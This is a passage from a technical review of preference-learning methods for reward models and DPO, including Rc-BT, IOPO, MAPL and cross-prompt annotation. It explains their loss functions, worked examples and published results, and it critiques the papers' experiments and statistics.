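No annotator has to judge these records, because a word count is enough to label them. The second record is still open to dispute, since the chicken recipe does not become a better answer when the user sets a length limit that it meets. Rc-BT, however, treats meeting an extra requirement as a merit.

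If $x^1$ is the prompt with the limit that the preferred answer breaks, and $x^2$ the prompt with the limit that the rejected answer meets, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{Rc}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x^1,y_w)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x^2,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second kind of record. Training uses the original records as well. In the DPO version, Rc-DPO, joint probabilities of prompt and answer replace the rewards, as described above.

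This loss has no obvious way to reduce length bias, because any part of the score that depends only on the answer cancels, just as a prompt offset cancels in an ordinary record. If a reward model adds 0.01 per word, the curry recipe gains 1.2 under both prompts and the loss stays the same. The new records therefore don't directly penalise a general bias towards long answers. Cai and colleagues suggest that once the network has learnt to recognise length explicitly, it stops using length as a stand-in for quality.

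The new records might also help simply by reinforcing the annotator's original choice, since one raises the curry's score for the original prompt and the other lowers the chicken's. Giving the preferred answer a limit it meets and the rejected answer one it breaks would help to separate the two explanations, but Cai and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Results for reward models and DPO

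The table compares ordinary reward models with Rc-BT and with ODIN, an earlier method that adds terms to the training loss to separate length from quality. The length test compares two answers with the same meaning, only one of which meets the length limit in the prompt. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Base model | Quality, ordinary | Quality, ODIN | Quality, Rc-BT | Length, ordinary | Length, Rc-BT |
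|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 51.8 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3 | 67.6 | 73.1 | 52.9 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6 | 60.9 | 72.4 | 49.0 | 93.3 |

Two models tested with only 40% of the new records got a little over 60% of the improvement in quality accuracy that the full set gave. When Cai and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, they added a comparison with R-DA, another method for removing length bias, and Rc-BT again came first.

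The gains were smaller when Cai and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and kept the same test. Their method beat ordinary reward models by 2.6 to 6.1 points, but it beat ODIN by only 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also adapted the method to formatting instructions in multiple-choice questions, where accuracy rose by 2.9 to 6.9 points.

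For the DPO experiments, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, ordinary DPO won 42.5% of the comparisons, DPO with a length penalty 42.6%, and Rc-DPO 64.3%. The average answer was 248 words long after ordinary DPO and 205 after Rc-DPO. The instructions to GPT-4o listed conciseness as a criterion, so part of Rc-DPO's gain may come from brevity. Brevity can't explain all of it, because the extended LIFT method produced even shorter answers, at 154 words, and won only 47.9%.

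The difference between Rc-DPO and LIFT is clearest when the prompt states a maximum length. Llama-3.1-8B-Base kept to the limit 13.6% of the time after training with ordinary DPO and 94.5% of the time after training with Rc-DPO. With the extended LIFT method it reached 98.8%, but its answers averaged fewer than seven words and won 0.25% of the comparisons on quality.

### Scoring the prompt and ignoring the answer

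A response-conditioned record requires only that $r(x_w,y)$ exceed $r(x_l,y)$. A reward model can satisfy this with the prompt offset alone, by giving each prompt a fixed score regardless of the answer. Rc-BT is meant to fix the opposite problem, in which the reward depends too little on the prompt.

A reward model trained only on the first kind of record, in which the prompt without a limit always wins, could fit the data by lowering the score of every prompt that contains a limit. Cai and colleagues tested this by leaving out one kind of record at a time. Without the second kind, the reward model gave an answer a lower score whenever the prompt contained a limit, even one that the answer met. Omitting the first kind also produced a bias. Quality accuracy in these experiments was between 50% and 59%, close to that of ordinary reward models, as one would expect if the models had mainly learnt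 an offset, which doesn't affect the choice between two answers to the same prompt. Cai and colleagues describe accuracy on the length test as around 50%, but their figures range from 33% to 46%, so these models chose the answer that broke the limit more often than not.

When the data include both kinds of record, the prompt without a limit wins one comparison and loses the other, so the presence of a limit no longer predicts the label. The number in the limit can still predict it, because answers meet loose limits more often than strict ones. A model could therefore favour high numbers in "words or less" and low numbers in "words or more".

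How well this works depends on how far the limits are from the answers' lengths. Suppose answers are evenly spread between 50 and 350 words, and every limit is a maximum. If broken limits are half the answer's length and met limits are one and a half times that length, a model that reads only the number can get 89% of the new records right. With limits 10% below and above the answer's length, it can get only 61%. Cai and colleagues require only that the answer break or meet the limit, so their limits can be loose, meaning far from the answer's length. Sun and colleagues put instructions in both prompts, so a missing instruction is no longer a clue, but the instructions can still be loose.

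The length test shows that Rc-BT models do more than score the prompt. It compares two answers under the same prompt, so a model that ignored the answers could do no better than chance. Rc-BT models scored between 84.6% and 93.3%. They might still give higher scores when the limit is looser, even if an answer meets both limits. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues scored pairs of answers under eight increasing limits, but they plotted the difference between the two scores, which cancels anything the limit adds to both. Scoring one answer under several limits, all of which it meets, would show whether the number itself changes the score. If looser limits do raise scores, answers to prompts with loose limits would pass a developer's score filter more easily.

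Rc-DPO training can also lower the loss by changing how likely the model is to write the words of the length limit, even if its answers stay the same.

Using the same two prompts with two answers, in opposite roles, removes the shortcut altogether. One prompt could ask for at most 100 words and the other for at least 110. The chicken recipe suits the first and the curry recipe the second. Suppose a model ignores the recipes and scores the first prompt higher by $d$. Its loss on the two response-conditioned records is

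$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest when $d = 0$. Any preference between the prompts costs more on one record than it gains on the other.

### Crossing two prompts with two answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, built such a design into a training method, Input-Output Preference Optimization, before Rc-BT appeared. They take two prompts that differ in some of their requirements and an answer that fits each. The two matching combinations, $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, form one group, and the two mismatched combinations form the other. The probability that the matching group is better is

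$$\sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2) - r(x_1,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1)\big)$$

Writing $h(x,y)$ for DPO's log-probability ratio, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the paper's objective simplifies to

$$L_{\mathrm{IOPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h(x_1,y_1) + h(x_2,y_2) - h(x_1,y_2) - h(x_2,y_1)\big)\Big]$$

Each prompt and each answer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Prompt offsets and normalising terms therefore cancel, and a general preference for long answers or loose limits can't reduce the loss.

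Zhang and colleagues describe the objective as combining preferences between answers with preferences between prompts. But the same four terms can be grouped as

$$\big[h(x_1,y_1) - h(x_1,y_2)\big] + \big[h(x_2,y_2) - h(x_2,y_1)\big]$$

which is the sum of the margins of two ordinary DPO records. In the terms used earlier, it is a margin comparison between two records with the same answers. IOPO thus uses no comparison that DPO couldn't get from the two records. It differs in applying the logistic function to the sum of the margins, whereas DPO applies it to each margin separately. If the margins are 5 and −1, the IOPO loss is only 0.02, although the model still has the answers to the second prompt in the wrong order. DPO's loss on that second record alone would be 1.31.

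#### Data and gains

The training data came from TRACE, a set of 119,345 instructions with an average of 4.4 requirements each. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a larger language model, expanded simple instructions into complex ones and answered them. For IOPO, it then added, deleted or revised requirements so that the first answer no longer complied, and wrote a new answer for the changed prompt. The researchers kept only answers that the same model gave full marks. They did not have people check the training set, so IOPO learnt from a language model's judgements of compliance rather than human choices.

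The experiments compared IOPO with supervised fine-tuning, PPO, DPO and the DPO variants ORPO and SimPO, on two base models and four benchmarks. IOPO scored highest on all eight measures for both models. Its largest gains over DPO came on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check.

In the main comparison, however, DPO used different data, for which Qwen2-72B-Instruct wrote a deliberately worse answer to each original prompt. An ablation in the same paper applies DPO's loss to the crossed data, so we can separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. The averages below are unweighted means of the eight published scores.

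| Training | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original data | 52.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| DPO, crossed data | 56.7 | 65.2 | 77.9 | 70.6 |
| IOPO, crossed data | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 72.0 |

On average, a little under half of IOPO's gain over DPO came from the data and the rest from the loss. For Llama on IFEval, nearly all of the gain came from the data. Changing the loss added only 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 2 points on a single score. A developer could get much of the benefit by training ordinary DPO on prompts whose small differences reverse the preference. IOPO also took 34 hours to train, compared with 26 for DPO, and used about twice as much memory.

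Zhang and colleagues also propose a cheaper version of the objective, which uses three of the four combinations:

$$2h(x_1,y_1) - h(x_1,y_2) - h(x_2,y_1)$$

The offsets do not cancel here because the expression contains $x_1$ with a total weight of 1 and $x_2$ with a weight of −1, so it leaves out the difference between the two normalising terms. It also lacks the matching pair $(x_2,y_2)$, which would counteract a general drop in the probabilities of answers to $x_2$. The reduced version scored about half a point below full IOPO on average. None of the paper's comparisons, including this one, tests for the prompt-only shortcut, which the full objective already blocks.

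### Contexts that reverse a preference

Crossed data can also test whether a reward model uses the prompt. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced datasets with more than 20,000 paired examples, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a context that determines which answer is better. Every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference, so a model that ignores the context can't do better than chance. In an earlier dataset, preferences with and without the context were highly correlated, so a model could do well without reading the context. GPT-4 Turbo generated the new examples, and the researchers chose clear cases, which made them fairly easy. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a model ignores the context than a high score is that it can interpret subtle contexts.

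*RMGAP* (2026) extends the idea to four answers in different styles. For each answer, a language model writes a prompt that makes it the best of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain the term to teenagers suits a chatty one. A reward model that ranked the answers without regard to the prompt would put the right one first for only one prompt in four. Three reward models from the Skywork family averaged between 64.7 and 70.0 on the benchmark, so they took some account of the prompt but often failed to adjust to it.

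The context can also be a user's earlier choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personalised reward models by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of those choices without changing the answers. The researchers keep only swaps that, under the dataset's rules, reverse the user's preference in the new comparison. They then count how often the model's prediction changes in the cases it first got right. A model that had guessed correctly from the answers alone would repeat its prediction, which would now be wrong.

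## Multi-level Aware Preference Learning: training within and between records

IOPO relies on a large language model to write its crossed prompts and to judge which answers comply. Multi-level Aware Preference Learning (MAPL), by Sun and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China, gets similar data from short programs. It starts from ordinary human preference records and adds instructions that a program can check. MAPL is meant for prompts with several instructions, some of which current models often miss or misread.

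MAPL trains on both response-conditioned comparisons, which Sun and colleagues call intra-sample, and margin comparisons, which they call inter-sample. They also trained models on only one kind of comparison, so their experiments give some direct evidence of what margin comparisons add.

### Programs that write instructions

Each program is a function that takes one or more answers, each marked True or False, and returns an instruction that the answers marked True meet and those marked False break. Sun and colleagues print one such function, which fills in the number in "Your response should contain at least … words". The number can't exceed the word count of any answer marked True and must exceed the word count of every answer marked False. The function picks a random number within these limits, or returns an empty text if no number fits.

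In the first dinner record, the annotator preferred a 120-word lentil curry recipe to an 80-word roast chicken recipe. To produce an instruction that the curry meets and the chicken breaks, the function sets a minimum length between 80 and 120 words, say 100. It can't produce an instruction that only the chicken meets, because the curry meets any minimum that the chicken does. That requires another function, which sets a maximum.

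Two details of the printed version could produce wrong labels. The random draw includes both ends of the range, so the function may return "at least 80 words", which the chicken answer meets. The procedure that assembles the prompt also doesn't check for empty instructions. If the only instruction that should separate the two answers comes back empty while others remain, the new prompt gives no basis for its label. The code that Sun and colleagues ran may well handle both cases.

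### Which comparisons get a label

When a prompt has several instructions, an answer can meet some and break others, so it may be unclear which of two prompts the answer suits better. MAPL therefore labels only some of the possible combinations.

For intra-sample data, the answer stays the same and the functions write two versions of the prompt. One version counts as better for that answer in either of these cases:

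- the answer meets every instruction in the better version and breaks at least one in the worse version;
- the answer meets at least one instruction in the better version and breaks every instruction in the worse version.

For inter-sample data, both answers stay the same, and MAPL compares the original prompt with a version that has added instructions:

- if the preferred answer meets every added instruction and the rejected answer breaks at least one, the margin should grow;
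- if the preferred answer breaks every added instruction and the rejected answer meets at least one, the margin should shrink.

The added instructions might, for example, require at least 100 words and at least three headings. The curry recipe is long enough but has no headings, while the chicken recipe has the headings but is too short. MAPL leaves such cases out because one would have to ask users whether this strengthens or weakens the preference for the curry.

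The paper's text and its algorithm differ on how the intra-sample prompts are built. According to the text, both versions of the prompt use the same functions with different arguments. The answer then follows every type of instruction at least as well under the better version as under the worse one, which makes the label hard to dispute. In the paper's pseudocode, the algorithm draws a separate set of functions for each version. The better version might then contain four instructions, of which the answer follows one, while the worse version contains a single instruction, which the answer breaks. A user who counted broken instructions would rank the worse version higher.

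### One record becomes five

With word counts as the only instructions, the dinner record could yield these comparisons:

| Source | Should be higher | Should be lower |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | Score of the curry, no limit | Score of the chicken, no limit |
| Intra-sample, curry | Its score with "at least 100 words" | Its score with "at least 150 words" |
| Intra-sample, chicken | Its score with "at least 60 words" | Its score with "at least 100 words" |
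| Inter-sample, growing margin | Curry's margin with "at least 100 words" | Curry's margin with no limit |
| Inter-sample, shrinking margin | Curry's margin with no limit | Curry's margin with "at most 100 words" |

Let $m(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ be the margin of the preferred answer under prompt $x$. The prompts $x_w$ and $x_l$ are those under which the margin should grow and shrink. For the intra-sample data, $x_w^1$ and $x_l^1$ are the better and worse prompts for the preferred answer, and $x_w^2$ and $x_l^2$ those for the rejected answer. For one original record, the three parts of the loss are

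$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(m(x)\big)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{intra}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_w^1,y_w) - r(x_l^1,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(x_w^2,y_l) - r(x_l^2,y_l)\big)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{inter}} = -\log \sigma\big(m(x_w) - m(x)\big) - \log \sigma\big(m(x) - m(x_l)\big)$$

MAPL averages each of its three parts over the dataset and adds them with equal weight. The DPO version replaces the rewards with log-probability ratios.

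Only $L_{\mathrm{BT}}$ depends on which answer the annotator chose. The intra-sample part doesn't, because each of its comparisons involves a single answer. The inter-sample part doesn't either, because both of its terms apply the same rule, that adding an instruction should raise the score of the answer that meets it relative to the answer that breaks it. This rule favours the curry in the "at least 100 words" term and the chicken in the "at most 100 words" term. If the annotator had preferred the chicken, the programs could have produced the same two comparisons with the roles swapped.

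One could therefore build MAPL's inter-sample data from any two answers to a prompt, without human feedback. The data train the model on how obeying an instruction should change a preference, but they don't record how strongly the annotator held the original preference. In theory, unlimited judgments on the same prompt would make a margin comparison redundant, but here nobody has judged the answers under the new prompts, so the only labels under those prompts come from the programs.

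### A smaller margin instead of a swapped label

If the prompt asks for at most 100 words, only the chicken recipe complies, although the annotator preferred the curry. Sun and colleagues compare MAPL with M-LIFT, their extension of LIFT from length limits to several instructions. M-LIFT handles this case by swapping the labels. It keeps each original record and adds two more, one with new instructions that only the preferred answer meets and one with new instructions that only the rejected answer meets, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one. Swapping makes sense if the word limit matters more to the user than whatever made the curry recipe better, but less if the chicken recipe is short because half the steps are missing.

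MAPL requires only that the curry's margin be smaller under the limit than without it. Suppose the reward model gives the curry a margin of 1 without a limit and 0.5 with "at most 100 words". The margins are in the right order, and MAPL's loss on this comparison is 0.47. M-LIFT's loss on the same prompt and answers is 0.97, because the model still scores the curry higher under the limit.

The swapped labels can also weaken what the model has learnt about quality. Consider a simple reward model that gives each recipe a quality score and adds 0.5 if it meets the instruction. The curry's quality score is 1 higher than the chicken's, so its margin is 1 without a limit, 1.5 with "at least 100 words" and 0.5 with "at most 100 words". The table shows how strongly each comparison pushes the difference in quality scores up or down, as calculated from the gradient of the loss:

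| Comparison | M-LIFT | MAPL |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| "At least 100 words" | +0.18 | 0 |
| "At most 100 words" | −0.62 | 0 |
| Total | −0.17 | +0.27 |

Together, M-LIFT's three records lower the probability this model assigns to the curry recipe being better, although the annotator preferred it. This effect shrinks as the bonus for meeting the instruction grows, and with a bonus of 2, their total effect is slightly positive. MAPL's added comparisons don't affect the quality scores because quality contributes equally to all three margins, so subtracting one margin from another cancels it.

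A model trained with MAPL may still end up preferring the chicken under the limit, even though Sun and colleagues are right that their data never reverse an annotator's choice. The loss keeps falling as the curry's margin under "at most 100 words" falls, even below zero. For this loss term to reach 0.05, the two margins must differ by about 3, so if the original margin is 1, the chicken must beat the curry by about 2 under the limit. With human labels, disagreement between annotators limits such gaps, because the loss is high when a model is too confident and someone chooses the other answer. A program always gives the same label, so the size of the gap depends on how long and how fast the model is trained.

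### Two opposite pushes on the original margin

Real reward models don't keep quality and compliance in separate scores. They can also satisfy an inter-sample comparison by changing the original margin. For example, a model can make the curry's margin under "at least 100 words" larger than its original margin, the one without a limit, by lowering the original, but it then unlearns part of the annotator's judgment. The comparison with "at most 100 words" counteracts this because it requires the original margin to be the larger one.

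If the three margins could change independently, the gradient of the inter-sample loss with respect to the original margin would be

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{inter}}}{\partial m(x)} = \sigma\big(m(x) - m(x_w)\big) - \sigma\big(m(x_l) - m(x)\big)$$

Training moves the margin against the gradient, so the term with $x_w$ lowers it and the term with $x_l$ raises it. With the margins from the example (1 without a limit, 1.5 and 0.5 with one), both terms have magnitude 0.38 and cancel. They cancel whenever the original margin lies halfway between the other two.

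When it doesn't, the inter-sample loss pulls it towards the midpoint. Suppose the curry's margin under "at most 100 words" has already dropped to −1. The upward push is then only 0.12, which leaves a net downward push of 0.26, almost enough to cancel the upward push of 0.27 from the annotator's own record. The inter-sample data can therefore interfere with the original preference, though less than if Sun and colleagues had used only the comparisons in which the margin should grow.

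Adding the two differences in the inter-sample loss removes the original margin altogether:

$$\big[m(x_w) - m(x)\big] + \big[m(x) - m(x_l)\big] = m(x_w) - m(x_l)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the quantity that IOPO increases, so prompt offsets also cancel here. MAPL increases it in two steps, with the original prompt in between.

### Data, baselines and amount of training

The human preferences came from OpenAssistant, which Cai and colleagues also used for Rc-BT. Sun and colleagues took the first turn of each English conversation and paired the answer annotators ranked first with the one they ranked second. The choice between them is presumably often close. Sun and colleagues used 90% of the records for training and 10% for testing.

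The paper doesn't give the number of records, but we can infer it from the results. Every reported reward model accuracy on the original test records is a multiple of 1/360, and every accuracy on the instruction test, which has two items per record, is a multiple of 1/720. This suggests 360 test records and about 3,240 training records, a small dataset for this kind of work.

The base models were Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all already trained to follow instructions. The baselines are M-LIFT, ordinary training on the original records, and MuSC, in which the model being trained breaks instructions apart and recombines them to produce its own preference data. MuSC needs its own dataset, so a difference between MuSC and MAPL may come from the data as well as the method. M-LIFT is the closer comparison because it uses the same records and functions as MAPL.

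MAPL also involves more training. Each experiment ran for five passes through its data, and MAPL's data contain five comparisons for every original record, compared with three for M-LIFT and one for ordinary training. With the stated batch size of 256, an ordinary reward model would get about 63 updates and a MAPL reward model about 316. For DPO, with a batch size of 8, the figures are about 2,000 and 10,000. These estimates assume that the baselines used the same settings as MAPL and that each comparison counts once in a batch. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation as a limitation, but they report no training times and no baseline with an equal number of updates.

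### Results for reward models

Sun and colleagues tested reward models in two ways. The quality test uses the held-out human records and measures how often the model gives the highest score to the answer that annotators ranked first. The instruction test pairs one answer with two prompts and measures how often the model gives the better-matched prompt the higher score. All figures are accuracies in percent.

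| Base model and test | Ordinary | M-LIFT | MuSC | MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, instructions | 64.17 | 77.22 | 69.03 | 91.81 |
| Qwen2-7B, instructions | 68.75 | 81.67 | 72.50 | 94.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 63.75 | 82.92 | 75.28 | 94.31 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quality | 60.56 | 60.00 | 55.28 | 61.94 |
| Qwen2-7B, quality | 61.94 | 60.56 | 61.39 | 63.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, quality | 62.22 | 61.67 | 60.28 | 63.33 |

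MAPL's lead on the instruction test is far too large to be chance, but the test favours MAPL because Sun and colleagues built the items in the same way as its intra-sample training data. M-LIFT is trained only on same-prompt comparisons, which leave the prompt offset undetermined, and the offset affects every score in this test. As with Rc-BT's training data, a model can also gain points here by scoring the prompt and ignoring the answer. It would have been fairer, and closer to how developers use reward models, to ask each model to choose between two answers to the same prompt, one containing several instructions.

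On the quality test, MAPL beats ordinary training by four to seven records out of 360, and M-LIFT falls behind it by two to five. These differences are smaller than the sampling error of a single accuracy on this test, which is about 2.6 points, or nine records. The results therefore give little reason to think that either method changes a reward model's judgment of quality. That judgment isn't very good to begin with, since always choosing the longer answer did almost as well on the OpenAssistant records that Cai and colleagues used for testing.

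### IFEval and MT-Bench

Sun and colleagues used IFEval to test models trained with DPO. Its 541 prompts, which Zhang and colleagues also used to test IOPO, cover 25 types of instruction. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the model follows every instruction. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that the model follows, so a model that follows two of a prompt's three instructions gets partial credit.

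| Base model and score | DPO | M-LIFT | MuSC | MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, prompt-level | 26.30 | 35.00 | 27.39 | 42.65 |
| Qwen2-7B, prompt-level | 49.26 | 56.30 | 48.53 | 57.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt-level | 67.04 | 70.40 | 64.88 | 71.51 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, instruction-level | 36.78 | 46.15 | 38.83 | 54.77 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruction-level | 59.13 | 64.54 | 58.90 | 66.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-level | 75.00 | 78.52 | 74.46 | 79.24 |

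MAPL has the highest score in every row. On the prompt-level score, it leads M-LIFT by 7.7 points for the smallest model but by only 1.2 and 1.1 points for the other two. MuSC did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on both larger models, although Sun and colleagues write that all three methods improved on DPO.

For the larger models, then, most of the gain over DPO comes from something M-LIFT and MAPL share, probably training on checkable instructions. It is hard to tell how far this training carries over to new kinds of instruction, because the paper doesn't list its functions. The one function it shows produces instructions that set a minimum word count, which IFEval also tests. If most of the others also match IFEval's types, M-LIFT and MAPL trained the models on much of what the benchmark tests, while ordinary DPO did not. This doesn't affect the comparison between M-LIFT and MAPL, since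 both use the same functions. Sun and colleagues say they haven't explored instructions that a program can't check, such as a request for a friendly tone.

On MT-Bench, where a strong language model grades answers in two-turn conversations, MAPL scored almost the same as ordinary DPO, with differences of −0.04 for Qwen2-7B (7.22 against 7.26) and +0.02 for Llama (7.75 against 7.73). M-LIFT scored 0.27 and 0.28 below DPO, as one would expect if swapped labels train a model to give less weight to quality. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so neither drop is conclusive by itself, but the two are similar in size and in the direction the mechanism would produce. MAPL avoided this drop, which is the best evidence for it over M-LIFT on the larger models, but it did not improve general answers over DPO.

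### What the margin comparisons contribute

None of these results separates the two parts of MAPL. For that, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO and one part at a time:

| Training | IFEval, prompt-level | IFEval, instruction-level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 49.26 | 59.13 |
| Intra-sample part only | 56.25 | 65.99 |
| Inter-sample part only | 54.04 | 62.53 |
| Both parts | 57.54 | 66.11 |

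Adding the inter-sample part to the intra-sample part raises the prompt-level score by 1.29 points and the instruction-level score by 0.12. The published percentages correspond to an increase from 306 to 313 prompts out of 544, and from 553 to 554 instructions out of 838. (IFEval contains only 541 prompts. Perhaps the evaluation was split over eight GPUs and repeated three prompts to make the shares equal.) A model can complete seven more prompts while following only one more instruction if more of its mistakes fall in the same prompts.

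A prompt-level score near 56% on about 540 prompts has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the difference between two such scores has one of about 3 points if the models answer separate sets of prompts. These two models answered the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison whose error depends on how many prompts only one model gets right. A net gain of seven prompts would reach two standard errors only if the models disagreed on no more than about 12, and separately trained models would normally disagree on many more. Training runs with different random seeds also give different models, and Sun and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that adding margin comparisons to response-conditioned ones has any benefit.

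The effects of the two parts seem to largely overlap, because their combined gain over DPO is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. On the prompt-level score, the separate gains are 6.99 and 4.78 points, which add up to 11.77, but the combined gain is 8.28. On the instruction-level score, the sum is 10.26 and the combined gain is 6.98. Sun and colleagues attribute the better combined result to "mutually reinforcing effects" between the parts, but in that case the combined gain should exceed the sum.

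This overlap is what one would expect from the algebra. Rearranging the comparison in which the margin should grow gives

$$m(x_w) - m(x) = \big[r(x_w,y_w) - r(x,y_w)\big] - \big[r(x_w,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the added instruction changes the preferred answer's score, and the second is how much it changes the rejected answer's score. A model that has learnt from intra-sample data to score answers higher for meeting an instruction will already get this comparison right. A model would fail only if it had learnt to score the prompts by themselves, because a prompt's own score cancels here. Margin comparisons should help most in that case, so the small gain suggests that intra-sample training hadn't made this model rely much on the prompt alone.

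Margin comparisons alone raised the scores by 4.8 points at the prompt level and 3.4 at the instruction level, but part of that gain may come from the larger amount of training. M-LIFT and the inter-sample part use nearly the same material, two answers under a prompt that favours one of them and a prompt that favours the other, and differ mainly in the loss. With swapped labels and ordinary same-prompt comparisons, M-LIFT scored 56.30 and 64.54. This is about two points above the inter-sample part on both measures, a difference that is again within sampling error.

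The stronger reason to use margin comparisons is that they may protect quality where swapped labels damage it. The ablation doesn't test this because it covers only IFEval. An MT-Bench score for the model trained with the inter-sample part alone would show whether margin comparisons avoid M-LIFT's drop. Ideally, someone would repeat all the runs with several seeds and an equal number of updates, on more than one base model.

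### Other uses of checkable instructions

MAPL discards the mixed cases, in which each answer meets some instructions and breaks others. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) uses them by reversing every instruction in the prompt that the chosen answer breaks, so that the answer complies fully. The rationale is that learning a constraint is not fundamentally different from learning its opposite. For the curry recipe without headings, "at least three headings" would become "fewer than three headings". Each recipe had met one of the two instructions, but now the curry recipe meets both and the chicken recipe breaks both. With a Llama 8B base model, the method beat DPO by 4.6 and 2.5 points on two sets of multi-turn conversations with complex instructions. A possible drawback is that some reversed prompts ask for things no user would want.

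A program that can check whether an answer follows an instruction can also supply a reward directly. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), several recent projects use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models on complex instructions. The model writes new answers and is rewarded according to the program's check, so this part of the training needs no preference pairs. The model can learn from its own mistakes, whereas MAPL's answers are fixed in advance. However, a reward for compliance alone doesn't encourage good writing, while MAPL's original human records do. Sun and colleagues didn't include a method of this kind among their baselines, so their results don't show whether the same programs are better used for pairs and margins.

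## Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels

Rc-BT and MAPL use programs to generate comparisons between prompts. In 2024, Sun, Shen and Ton proposed a simpler approach that keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and changes only what annotators see. Annotators compare two prompt-answer pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset, so the prompts almost always differ. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025 under a new title, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*.

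They argue that annotators make fewer mistakes on such pairs. In their simulations, reward models trained on cross-prompt labels were also better at finding the best answer to a single prompt, although that task never involves a comparison between prompts.

### Why annotators would make fewer mistakes

The argument starts from the idea that people find it hard to choose between two answers of nearly equal quality. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards, the probability of a correct label is

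$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta\,|\Delta|)$$

Here $\beta$ measures the annotator's skill and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. An annotator with $\beta = 0$ guesses at random. With $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, and the annotator is right 95% of the time when the rewards differ by 3.

Suppose the rewards of a model's answers to any one prompt follow a normal distribution. The average accuracy of the labels then depends only on $\beta^2$ times the variance of the reward difference:

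| $\beta^2$ × variance of the difference | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Sun, Shen and Ton report these four percentages for the variance of a single reward. According to their formula, the percentages apply to the variance of the difference between two rewards, which is twice as large for answers to the same prompt.

Let $v$ be the variance of the rewards within one prompt and $u$ the variance of the average reward across prompts. Two answers to the same prompt share its average, so the difference between their rewards has variance $2v$. For answers to different prompts, the difference has variance $2v + 2u$. If $u = v$, this is twice the same-prompt variance, and annotators who label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly would label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

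Cross-prompt pairs can be easier to label correctly than same-prompt pairs, even when all prompts have the same average reward. Suppose half the prompts are simple factual questions on which all the model's answers are almost equally good, and on the other half the rewards have a variance of 1. With $\beta = 1$, annotators label about 50% of same-prompt pairs correctly on the factual questions and 72.5% on the rest, or 61.3% overall. When answers are paired at random across prompts, only a quarter of the pairs contain two factual answers. Half contain one answer of each kind, and annotators label 67.5% of those correctly, which brings the overall accuracy to 64.4%.

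### The theorem and its assumptions

Sun, Shen and Ton first prove that cross-prompt pairs have larger reward differences on average if the rewards are normally distributed. Their main theorem extends the result to label accuracy and to other distributions. It requires the rewards for every prompt to follow the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution, which may be shifted and stretched differently for each prompt. It also requires accuracy to rise with the reward difference at a decreasing rate, as it does in the formula above.

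The proof has three steps. First, shifting a symmetric, single-peaked distribution away from zero raises the expected accuracy, which handles prompts with different average rewards. Second, because accuracy levels off as the reward difference grows, a pair that mixes a prompt with widely spread rewards and one with narrowly spread rewards has an expected accuracy at least as high as the average of two same-prompt pairs, one from each prompt. Third, averaging over randomly drawn prompts gives the theorem. The second step assumes that the difference between two rewards has a distribution of the same shape as a single reward's, only wider. This holds for normal distributions but not for every symmetric one, so the proof as written doesn't cover the general case.

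The formula also assumes that annotators are equally skilled at judging both kinds of pair, which matters more in practice. Under this assumption, a difference of 1 between two recipes for the same request is as easy to see as a difference of 1 between a recipe and a tax form. When $u = v$, the whole gain in accuracy disappears if $\beta$ is 29% lower for cross-prompt pairs, and only human labels can show whether it is.

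### The experiments

In their experiments, Sun, Shen and Ton used existing open-source reward models, which they call golden reward models, instead of human annotators. The golden model scored both sides of each comparison, and they then drew a label at random with the probabilities given by the formula.

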